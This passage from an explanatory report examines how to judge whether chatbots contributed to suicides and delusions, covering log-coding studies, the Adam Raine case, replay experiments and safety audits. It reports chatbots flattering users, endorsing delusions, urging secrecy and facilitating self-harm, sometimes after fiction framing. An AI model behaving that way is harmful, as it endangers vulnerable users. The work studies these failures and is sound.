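Finally, reviewers write down the rival explanations for each turn and what each predicts. If an illness was getting worse by itself, the person's messages to friends should have darkened too, perhaps before the chatbot said anything harmful. If the chatbot contributed, the change should come after its replies, and the person may start to repeat its arguments. If it supplied information, the browser history may show whether the person had already found it elsewhere. If the person arrived with a settled plan and the chatbot urged them towards help every time, the chatbot probably did not cause the death.

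### Nineteen logs of delusional conversations

Moore and colleagues have done the largest published coding exercise of this kind, on 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Many of the 19 came from the Human Line Project, the support group whose web form produced the 185 accounts of harm. All had shown signs of delusional thinking, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Where the researchers knew the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

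The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, which they cut to 28. Some codes describe the user's behavior, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others describe the chatbot's, such as claiming to be sentient. The 391,562 messages were too many to code by hand, so the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context.

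To check the results, three researchers coded each of 560 sampled messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.61. Gemini's agreement with their majority answer was 0.57, so Gemini looks almost as consistent as a human coder.

Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms, though. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages to which a majority of the researchers applied a code, but the researchers rejected 116 of the 299 messages it flagged. They confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages it flagged under the most serious code, which is for the chatbot facilitating self-harm. In one apparent false alarm, the chatbot was describing a mystical resurrection.

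Because suicidal messages were so sensitive, two researchers read all 81 that Gemini had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. They also looked at the three messages after each one. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the person to help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

The last figure is about seven of the 69 messages. The researchers confirmed the users' messages by hand, but Gemini labeled the replies. If only three in ten of those labels were right, the true number would be about two. Gemini may have been more accurate here than elsewhere, because a reply is easier to interpret just after someone has mentioned suicide. The percentage is still too uncertain to use as an error rate for ChatGPT.

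The 56.4% is also hard to interpret. Three consecutive messages include only one or two chatbot replies, so a chatbot that first asked a careful question and gave a hotline number a little later would count as having failed to refer. The count of 69 suicidal messages is probably too low, because the researchers did not search by hand for messages Gemini had missed, such as those that used a euphemism.

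The study shows that chatbots sometimes responded very badly to people in a fragile state. It can't show how much those responses contributed to the harm, because everyone in it had been harmed and the team excluded logs with no sign of delusions. For example, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, but the rate might be just as high for users who weren't harmed.

### The dispute over Adam Raine's logs

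Adam Raine used ChatGPT for homework at first and later confided in it. His parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, offered to help him write a farewell note and became his closest confidant. By March 2025 he was spending about four hours a day on it, according to the complaint.

According to the complaint, as reported by Tech Policy Press, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam, who mentioned it 213 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI says in its court filing that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats shows the chatbot did not cause his death (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

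Even if all of these counts are accurate, they don't establish whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. The table shows how four invented replies would affect the two totals.

| Reply | Adds to mentions of "suicide" | Adds to referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and urges the user to call | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the same number, then helps to write a farewell note | Yes | Yes |
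| Asks directly whether the user is thinking of suicide | Yes | No |
| Advises the user to hide their distress from their family | No | No |

The best and worst replies can look identical in both counts. Each time ChatGPT named the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, it added to the total of 1,275, so a more careful chatbot could have had a higher total.

The six-to-one ratio also depends heavily on how much each side wrote. Tuquero quotes 32 words that Adam wrote about ChatGPT being his only friend, and reports that the reply was 384 words long, 12 times as many. If that exchange were typical, ChatGPT would have mentioned suicide half as often per word as Adam did. One exchange can't show what was typical, but anyone with the full log could quickly calculate the rate.

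Even counts of referrals differ by source. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers. OpenAI's figure is more than 100. The Post may have counted only explicit warnings, while OpenAI also included suggestions to talk to someone Adam trusted. If both used a shared codebook, they would at least be counting the same kinds of messages.

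It would be more useful to know what share of Adam's suicidal messages ChatGPT answered by urging him to seek help, and whether that share fell over time. A hundred referrals could mean that it did this nearly every time, or that it did so early on and then mostly stopped.

The 377 flagged messages are better evidence because they have dates. The complaint says they rose from two or three a week to more than 20. The rise suggests that Adam's distress was increasing, and the flags show that OpenAI's software detected signs of danger while he was alive. But he was also using ChatGPT more, so the number of flags would have risen even if the share of worrying messages had stayed the same. The software also assigned more than 50% confidence to only 181 of the 377 flags, and more than 90% to only 23.

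Particular exchanges can be more informative than any total. According to court records that Tuquero quotes, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT advised him not to, and suggested that their conversation be the place where someone really saw him. This reply is the most important passage in the published excerpts, even though the quoted part does not contain the word "suicide", because Adam was considering an act that might have saved him and ChatGPT argued against it.

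To judge how much that reply mattered, a reviewer would need to know whether Adam had been about to leave the sign, whether he raised the idea again, and whether anyone would have acted on it. According to MLex, OpenAI points out that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. If those people had missed earlier signs, they might have missed this one too. But the log contains only Adam's account of what they noticed, which may be unreliable because he was 16 and depressed.

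OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it. If that is true, ChatGPT did not start those thoughts, but it could still have been the reason he acted on them that April.

### Why single replies mislead

Rottenberg asked ChatGPT three times to write a farewell note to her parents, and it refused twice before agreeing. A reviewer who read only one of the three replies, chosen at random, would probably have concluded that the safeguards worked.

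*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that reviewers and safety testers should study the whole conversation, because risk usually builds across it. The paper compares grading only the final reply to assessing a trainee doctor on the last sentence of an interview. It suggests recording when the first worrying sign appears, whether the chatbot challenges it, and whether the person becomes more certain over time.

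There is decent evidence that chatbots perform worse as conversations get longer. The paper cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did worse over several turns than in one. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first but "after many messages over a long period of time" give an answer that violates its safeguards (Information Age).

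But a long log will contain more harmful replies even if the chatbot never gets worse. Suppose the chance that a reply is harmful stays at one in 1,000. A log with 20 replies then has a 2% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, and a log with 2,000 replies has an 86% chance. To show drift, reviewers need to find that the rate of harmful replies rose during the conversation.

Drift could also come from the person, whose messages may draw worse replies as the illness worsens. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two influences using the logs of the same 19 people. Their statistical model uses earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. It predicted the users' messages significantly better when it included the chatbot's earlier messages than when it used only the users' own.

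A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages affected its later replies for longer still, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users mostly trigger sharp rises in delusion and chatbots sustain them.

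This is better evidence than a simple correlation because it uses the order of events, but the study acknowledges that order alone does not prove cause. For example, a user might hint at a belief too vaguely for the coding to register it, and the chatbot might then spell it out. If the user later states the belief openly, the model will treat the chatbot as the source of an idea the user already had. The study is about delusions, and nobody knows whether suicidal thinking follows the same pattern.

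Analyzing a chat transcript cannot fully reveal the person's state of mind. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. So calm messages in the last week before a death do not mean that the person was no longer at risk.

### Borrowing the scales for drug reactions

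Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug, and they have developed graded scales for judging a single case. The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and a monitoring centre in Uppsala, sorts cases into six categories. As *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* explains, a reaction is "possible" if the timing fits but something else could also explain it. "Probable" requires ruling out other causes and, where applicable, improvement after the treatment stops. For "certain", the reaction should also return if the patient restarts the treatment.

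The Naranjo scale instead assigns points to the answers to ten questions. According to *Adverse Drug Reactions in an Intensive Care Unit*, total scores range from −4 to 13, and a reaction is doubtful at 0 or below, possible at 1 to 4, probable at 5 to 8 and definite at 9 or more. Most of the questions don't apply well to a suicide after chatbot use.

| Naranjo question | Yes | No | For a suicide after chatbot use |
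|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | No points, because general causation is unproven |
| Did it happen after the exposure began? | +2 | −1 | Applies, but is true of every user who dies |
| Did the person improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | Impossible after a death |
| Did it return after restarting? | +2 | −1 | Impossible after a death |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | +2 | Applies, and decides most of the result |
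| Did it also happen on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No equivalent |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in the body? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | Applies, but distress can also increase use |
| Did earlier exposure cause something similar? | +1 | 0 | Applies if earlier crises also occurred during use |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | Confirms the death, not the chatbot's part in it |

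Even if every usable answer pointed to the chatbot, a suicide could score only 7, so no case could count as definite.

If the complaint's account of the chats is true, Adam Raine's case would get 2 points for timing and 1 each for dose, for earlier attempts while he was using ChatGPT, and for objective confirmation. The rest of the score depends on whether his earlier suicidal thoughts count as another possible cause, and the scale gives no guidance on that. Counting them subtracts a point, for a total of 4, or "possible", while not counting them adds 2, for a total of 7, or "probable".

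Drug reactions can have the same problem. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* describes a patient who became psychotic after taking an antibiotic. The case also scored 4, but would have scored 7 if the doctors could have ruled out the patient's other drugs.

The question about other causes is also the wrong one for suicide, because a death can have several causes and finding one doesn't rule out the others. A better question would be whether the person would probably have died at about that time from the other causes alone.

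Stopping and restarting are more useful as evidence when the outcome is suicidal thoughts instead of death. If someone's suicidal thoughts eased whenever they stopped using an app and returned whenever they went back to it, that would be fairly good evidence that the app contributed to them. The reason for stopping matters a great deal, because a person who stops when they go into hospital may improve because of the treatment. A lost phone or a service outage is a fairer test, since neither has much to do with how the person was feeling. The log would show these gaps. However, losing a companion could itself be upsetting, which might hide an improvement.

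So a reviewer could use the questions without adding up a total score. Separate answers on timing, dose, interruptions and other causes would show readers where the uncertainty lies, whereas a rating of "possible" could describe almost any suicide by someone who used a chatbot heavily. The WHO-UMC category for cases with too little information to assess would also be useful, particularly when nobody can get the complete chat log.

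### Hindsight and missing messages

People who read a log after a death already know how it ended. Matthew Raine (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that, "looking back", it was clear to him that ChatGPT had changed his son's behaviour and taken his life. Professionals have the same problem. NPR gave Rottenberg's log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity and who knew that Rottenberg had died. Whiteside pointed out that ChatGPT had not explored why Rottenberg was hiding her thoughts from her therapist. That seems a fair criticism, but the same omission might have seemed minor in the log of someone who recovered.

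Hindsight can make a weak predictor of suicide look like a strong one. About 1.8 million people a week may show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT, if OpenAI's percentage still holds. Suppose that 200 of them die by suicide that week, and that growing secrecy appears in 90% of their logs but in only 5% of the others. Of the people who showed growing secrecy, 180 would die that week and about 90,000 would not, so the sign would be followed by death in about 1 in 500 cases. Secrecy would still seem an obvious warning sign to anyone who read only the 200 logs.

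Researchers could measure hindsight bias by giving the same chat log to two groups of clinicians and telling only one group that the user died. If that group rated the chatbot's replies as much more dangerous, the difference would be due to hindsight.

Readers also rarely see the full transcripts. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) criticizes the Raines' lawsuit for quoting "selective portions" of Adam's chats. OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, so outsiders could not check its own selection either. In December 2025, the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

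*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* refers to more than 3,000 messages about Adam's mental health and suicidal thoughts. Excerpts from a log that long can support very different accounts, because one side could accurately quote ten pages of referrals to help and the other ten pages of alarming replies. Adam also talked to ChatGPT about politics, philosophy, girls and family drama, according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database. Without those conversations, a reader can't tell how much of his ChatGPT use concerned suicide.

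Chat transcripts can be incomplete or misleading because the person who died may have deleted chats, used a second account or told the chatbot things that were not true.

The company has the most complete record, but it is also the defendant when a family sues. A family can usually export the visible messages, while the company may also hold hidden instructions, safety scores and records of which model version produced each reply. Ideally, reviewers would get all of this from the company soon after a death, before routine deletion, and have someone independent confirm that it is complete, so that both sides could argue from the same record.

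### Logs from people who survived

Suppose a chatbot advised someone not to tell their family how they felt, and the person later died. Reviewers can't tell how much the advice matters without knowing how often the chatbot gives the same advice to people who survive.

Accounts from living users suggest that some features of chat logs that seem ominous are common. Besides their survey, Varadarajan and colleagues analysed 100 Reddit posts about using AI for mental health support. The posters described frequent use, feeling understood, immediate relief and worry about relying on AI too much. Finding these features in a dead person's log is therefore weak evidence that they contributed to the death.

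Control transcripts would allow a proper comparison. For each person who died, researchers would find several people who had sent a similarly worrying message to the same model version in the same month and were still alive a few months later. Raters who did not know who had died would code the chatbot's subsequent replies. If the chatbot had advised secrecy in 30% of the logs in each group, the advice would not look dangerous. If it had done so in 30% of the logs of people who died but only 10% of the survivors' logs, the odds ratio would be about 3.9.

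Detecting a difference that large would take only about 60 deaths and 60 controls, by the same formula as for case-control studies. If the figures were 6% and 2%, it would take about 370 of each. As in any case-control study, the deaths could not come from lawsuits, because those probably over-represent cases with the worst replies.

Matching people who sent similar messages would reduce confounding but not remove it, since two people can write the same sentence and have different histories. But chatbot replies are partly random, so people who write nearly identical messages sometimes get different replies by chance. Comparing those people is close to running a small randomised experiment. Researchers can also replay the same message to a model many times to see how much its replies vary.

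Getting the control logs would be harder than analysing them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes that clinicians invite patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link them to health records such as hospital admissions and self-harm. The collection would include people who got better, but only those who saw a clinician and were willing to share very private conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that companies give independent researchers anonymised data on confirmed harms and on borderline cases, in which the pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm. Those borderline cases could serve as controls. A company could draw them at random from its own records instead of relying on volunteers, but it would still have to find out which of those users were alive.

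## Can a death be traced to a trait of the model?

Even if reviewers read a dead person's chat log and agree that one reply probably contributed to the death, they still have to explain why the chatbot produced it. The explanation affects what the company should fix and estimates of how many other users are in danger.

### Four explanations

The reply may have been a rare random failure. Chatbot replies are partly random, so the same message can get an acceptable reply almost every time and, rarely, a terrible one. With enough users, even a very unlikely reply will reach someone.

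It may instead reflect a disposition, a stable tendency of the model to respond in a certain way across similar situations. Sycophancy is the best-known example, and it can come from training. When a ChatGPT update turned out too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). A model trained to win approval may also agree with a user who says their situation is hopeless.

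A third possibility is product design, which covers everything the company builds around the model, such as memory of earlier chats, hidden instructions, an invented persona and sessions with no time limit. Two apps that run the same model can respond very differently to a suicidal user.

Finally, the user may have steered the chatbot away from its normal behaviour, for instance by presenting a request as fiction. A user can also do this unintentionally by building a shared story with the chatbot over several weeks, because the model generates each reply as a continuation of the earlier conversation.

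These explanations can all apply to the same reply. For example, a user's story may lead to a harmful answer only if the model is sycophantic and the app remembers past chats.

### Harm without an aim

If a chatbot fails once in every million conversations, a billion conversations will contain about 1,000 failures. If a journalist found 50 of those disturbing transcripts, readers might reasonably wonder whether the chatbot was trying to hurt people, even though it didn't fail in about 999,999,000 other conversations.

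Evidence that a model aimed to cause harm would have to show it continuing to push towards that harm when circumstances changed, for example by trying another argument after the user rejected the first. Harm across a population isn't enough to show such an aim. Neither is a harmful tendency, since training that rewards agreement can produce a model that agrees with suicidal people without any goal that concerns their deaths.

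The average failure rate also can't distinguish bad luck from a disposition. Suppose a model never fails in ordinary conversations but fails half the time in one unusual kind, which makes up one in 500,000 conversations. Its average too is one failure per million conversations, but people in that unusual kind of conversation face a 50% risk of a failure.

### Replaying the decisive reply

Investigators can separate the explanations by rerunning the model from the point just before the reply. If they generate 100 new replies and the true failure rate in that conversation is 5%, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the rate is one in a million, they will almost certainly see none. They can then change one thing at a time.

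| Test | Rare random failure | Disposition | Product design | User steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the reply 100 times | Almost never recurs | Recurs often | Recurs often if the app's settings are the same | Recurs often if the user's framing is the same |
| Replay on other model versions | Rare on all of them | Common on some versions, rare on others | Common on all of them inside the same app | Common on any version that accepts the framing |
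| Remove memory or earlier turns | Still rare | Still common | Less common | Less common if those turns set up the framing |
| Reword the user's request | Still rare | Still common | Still common | Less common |

Real results will often be mixed. In this invented example, a user asks for something harmful and says it is for a novel.

| Replay | Harmful replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Exact conversation | 40 |
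| Same, with memory off | 35 |
| Same as first row, without the mention of a novel | 4 |
| Same as first row, on a later model | 2 |

This wasn't a freak accident. Memory may have made no difference, since chance could easily explain a gap of five. Mentioning a novel mattered a great deal. The model mattered a great deal too, since a later version gave only two harmful replies to the same request. It is accurate to say both that the user tricked the model and that the model was unsafe.

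Replays are biased because investigators choose a reply for being bad, so new replies will tend to look better even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Investigators can reduce this bias by comparing new replies with each other, as the table does, instead of with the original.

The exact model may also be unavailable. By May 2025, ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates (Willison, 2025), so the name alone does not identify the model a user was talking to. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared tests of GPT-5 from August and October 2025 that used the same API, the connection through which developers reach a model without the app. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but the ratio had roughly reversed by October. Investigators who replayed an August conversation in October could therefore have tested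 a model that behaved differently and wrongly cleared the one the user had talked to.

Even the format of the old conversation may matter. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish a real exchange of turns from a history that researchers paste into one long prompt. Pasting changes where each message sits and how concentrated the information is.

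### Do harmful replies recur?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest replay of real conversations, by the same group that coded the logs of 19 people with delusions. The group took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people, each up to 20 messages long, and had newer and older models answer the user's messages. For each message, the model received the original conversation up to that point, without its own answers from earlier tests. Another AI model then checked the answers for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

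About 86% of the original replies, most of them written by GPT-4o, showed the delusion-related behaviours under study, compared with 50% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations. The rate of facilitating harm fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers had deliberately chosen bad stretches of conversation. The replay also lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, and it may have used a different version of GPT-4o. Still, rare random failures would have nearly vanished on a second run, so behaviours that recur in half of the replies are ones the model readily produces in that kind of conversation.

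Research using simulated conversations supports a similar answer. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, a study in *Nature Medicine*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns per conversation. Another AI model scored the 810 conversations for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10.

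About three-quarters of the variation in scores came from which chatbot was talking to which kind of user. The rest came from differences between repeats of the same pairing, so chance played a fairly small part. Average scores ranged from close to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to much higher for Grok 4, and newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. But a study of 810 conversations can't detect failures that happen once in a million, so it can't rule out that some deaths follow such a failure.

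Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, also isolated the model's contribution, by giving four models the same user messages. They started from 18 reported cases of harm, three each for suicide, depression, psychosis, anorexia, addiction and homicide. They used GPT-5 to turn these cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and to write the users' messages in advance. The resulting conversations totalled 157,054 turns.

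On the suicide scenarios, an AI judge rated 91.9% of GPT-5's replies as improving the situation, compared with 63.1% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Sao10K Euryale, a model hobbyists adapted for role-play, made things worse in 58.7% of its replies. The users' messages were identical, so they can't explain these differences. GPT-5's lead may be somewhat inflated, because the judge was GPT-5-mini, a smaller related model. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that AI judges were more lenient towards replies from the same model, but found no general leniency towards models from the same company.

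The paper attributes 96.1% of the variance in safety to the model, the type of harm and the stage of the crisis, and only 3.1% to the user's age, sex and income. These are presumably shares of the variance that its statistical model explained, which was a small part of the total. The percentages also don't show whether users can steer a chatbot, because the simulated users never reacted to its replies.

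### The effect of a long conversation

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested how earlier turns affect a model's replies. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave five models the same worrying messages after none of that conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it. Each model treated the earlier replies as its own. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them.

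| Model | Result with more of the conversation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Average risk rose from 0.77 to 1.50 to 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Risk rose |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Already high with no history (1.65), with no clear change |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Stayed low-risk and did more to protect the user |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Risk fell slightly, and it did more to protect the user |

A long conversation therefore isn't dangerous with every model. Lee's history led GPT-4o further into the delusion but gave Claude and GPT-5.2 more evidence that he was unwell. A reviewer who blames "long sessions" for a death would need to show that the model involved gets worse in them.

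The study has 200 replies but only one history, so Lee's conversation may be unusual. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises its small number of models and its loosely controlled script. The longer histories were also more delusional, and a 116-turn conversation without delusions might have had no effect. Nicholls and colleagues generated one reply for nearly every test. When they generated five more for each of two tests, Claude took the same position every time, and Grok affirmed the user's veiled suicidal thoughts four times and hedged once. This very small version of the resampling test suggests that the results were not mainly due to chance.

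*DelusionEval* helps separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same real conversations, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After they adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown each kind of behaviour, an extra 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4 points.

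### Who is steering?

Weilnhammer and colleagues found 482 conversations in which a chatbot's reply first reached 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. In each, they rewrote the preceding user message to be calmer, generated a reply to it, and compared that with a new reply to the original message. The replies to the calmer messages were much safer. This also counts against the idea that the model aimed at harm, because there would be little reason to expect such a model to reply more safely to a calmer message. But calmer messages are easier to answer safely, and people in a crisis can't be expected to write calmly.

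The team then rewrote the chatbot's concerning reply and left the user's message unchanged. The next reply was again safer, and a difference of about 0.4 points remained over five turns with no clear sign of fading. Relative to how much the results varied, the immediate effect was about a quarter of the effect of changing the user's message. This result fits Mehta and colleagues' analysis of real logs, in which the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more than anything else to sustain delusions. A company could therefore reduce some of the harm by catching the first bad reply, whether the user or the chatbot started the drift.

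Small changes in framing can greatly change a model's response. Grok told a user with no earlier conversation that it had no feelings for him. When Nicholls and colleagues gave it a name and mentioned discoveries that it and the user had made together, it said it loved him. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares delusional users with equally distressed users who have no delusions. Delusions made the models more likely to step in when distress was mild, but this pattern did not hold as distress grew. The model used was still the best predictor of safety failures.

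Sometimes the model, rather than the user, labels the conversation as fiction. In *DelusionEval*, one Qwen model often classed real people's delusional conversations as creative writing or role-play in its written reasoning, and used that to justify going along with them. If a company argues that a user presented a request as a story, reviewers should check whether the user or the model mentioned a story first.

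### Model or app?

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT through the app and through the API. A simulated user had 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and two people graded every reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and in the app it referred users to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. If the underlying models were the same, as OpenAI's documentation suggests, the app made GPT-4o considerably safer.

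Most of the studies above used the API, so their scores may not match what users of the app experienced. The 20-turn tests in the app also left out memory, and memory might have made the app more dangerous.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products as the public uses them, between May and July 2026. A simulated user in a suicidal crisis had 120 conversations with each of eight chatbots. The user had suicidal thoughts but no plan in half of the conversations, and had a plan in the other half. The researchers counted harmful behaviours such as validating hopelessness, replacing professional care and giving dangerous information.

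| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI personas ran on the same model and scored almost equally badly, so the persona is not the main reason for the high rate. The main reason could be the model, its hidden instructions or another part of the product. The scores also depend on GPT-5.4, which judged all the conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their review does not show how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them.

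Recognising a crisis wasn't enough to make a chatbot safe. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm. When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the share of conversations with at least five harmful behaviours fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok.

### Why test scores can't be multiplied into deaths

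Claude Sonnet 5, the safest chatbot in the table, still showed at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of its conversations. Multiplying figures like these by the estimated 1.8 million suicidal ChatGPT users a week does not establish that there are hundreds of thousands of dangerous conversations.

The test conversations are much harder for the model than ordinary ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users to provoke a failure, and a conversation could end as soon as one occurred. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate depends on how hard the tester tries.

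*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a chatbot's failure rate can differ between tests and real use. A chatbot built for mental health support produced harmful content in up to 11.27% of responses on tests about suicide and self-harm. In 20,000 real conversations, the team found three mentions of self-injury that the chatbot had missed, and found no suicidal user who had not received crisis resources. Much of the difference arises because most real conversations don't involve self-harm. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the chatbot, so an independent review might find more failures.

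Tests can also understate how badly a model behaves in real use. GPT-4o behaved worse in the original logs than in the replay, and few tests include months of memory. Moore and colleagues warn that their method of removing names may have given models clues that they were being tested.

Even a perfect failure rate would not give the number of deaths.

extra deaths = people at risk × share who get a harmful reply × extra chance of death from that reply

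Suppose 1.8 million people are at risk in a week and 1% of them get a harmful reply. If each such reply adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, about two people die as a result, and 18 die if the added chance is 1 in 1,000. Safety tests help estimate only the share who get a harmful reply, and nobody has measured the added chance of death.

### GPT-4o as a natural experiment

People link delusions and suicides to GPT-4o more often than to any other model, and plaintiffs have called its design defective. OpenAI changed the model several times on known dates, so researchers could in principle check whether harm rose and fell with the changes.

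| Change | What we would expect if it mattered | Why the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: ChatGPT can draw on more of a user's past chats | More harm among people with memory on | The sycophantic update came out in the same month |
| 25 April 2025: sycophantic update, withdrawn from 28 April | A brief rise in harm, then a fall | A few days are too short for slow harm to develop |
| August 2025: GPT-5 becomes the default | Less harm, mostly among people who lost GPT-4o | Publicity about the Raine lawsuit began in the same month |
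| 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4o | Less harm among its remaining users | Losing a companion may itself cause distress |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the April update not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. But only people who used ChatGPT during those few days encountered it, so it can't explain harm that built up over months. The weakness also predated the update. In tests by Nicholls and colleagues, the version whose risk score nearly tripled over Lee's conversation was the original GPT-4o from May 2024. That model could also take in far more of a conversation at once than GPT-4 could (128,000 tokens, or word fragments, up from 8,192), which made long shared delusions possible.

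There is good evidence that GPT-5 models are less prone to this. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-4o also referred users to help mostly early in the conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. In *DelusionEval*, delusion-related behaviour rose from 32.3% in the older GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. That comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the researchers picked conversations that had gone wrong, mostly with GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues did not choose their conversations that way, so their result is stronger evidence of a difference between the models.

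A difference in behaviour between models does not by itself show a difference in deaths. In the original 19 logs, 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o, but that model was ChatGPT's main one for much of the period, and Moore and colleagues had too little data from GPT-5 to compare the two.

### Was it just growth?

In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. Masley (2025) argues in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* that this timing fits a harmless model as well as a harmful one. He notes that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled around April and May, so the number of users with delusions should have doubled too. By his very rough estimate, more than two million people prone to religious delusions were already using chatbots every week.

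Growth in the number of users must explain part of the increase. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and the company reported 800 million in early October. If the risk per user stayed the same, cases would have risen by 60%, or doubled if Masley's figure is right.

But reports seem to have risen by more than that. Nicholls and colleagues note that people rarely reported delusions linked to GPT-4o during its first year. Growth also can't easily explain why so many of the people harmed were experienced users. In the accounts that gave a figure, the median length of use was 12 months, so at least half of these people had probably started before the spring of 2025.

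Publicity is a better alternative explanation than growth, because it can multiply reports even if nothing else changes. Nicholls and colleagues find the timing suggestive but can't tell whether cases rose or people just paid more attention. The cluster is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o's sycophancy caused harm, while the replays and audits are much better evidence that GPT-4o had a dangerous disposition.

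### Staggered releases

A company could separate an update's effect on reported crises from the effects of growth and publicity by releasing the update to randomly chosen groups at different times. In this invented example, two equally large groups of users get the same update four weeks apart. Growth and publicity raise the number of reported crises by 20% in each period, and the update raises it by 30%.

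| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (update in week 5) | 100 | 156 | 187 |
| Group B (update in week 9) | 100 | 120 | 187 |

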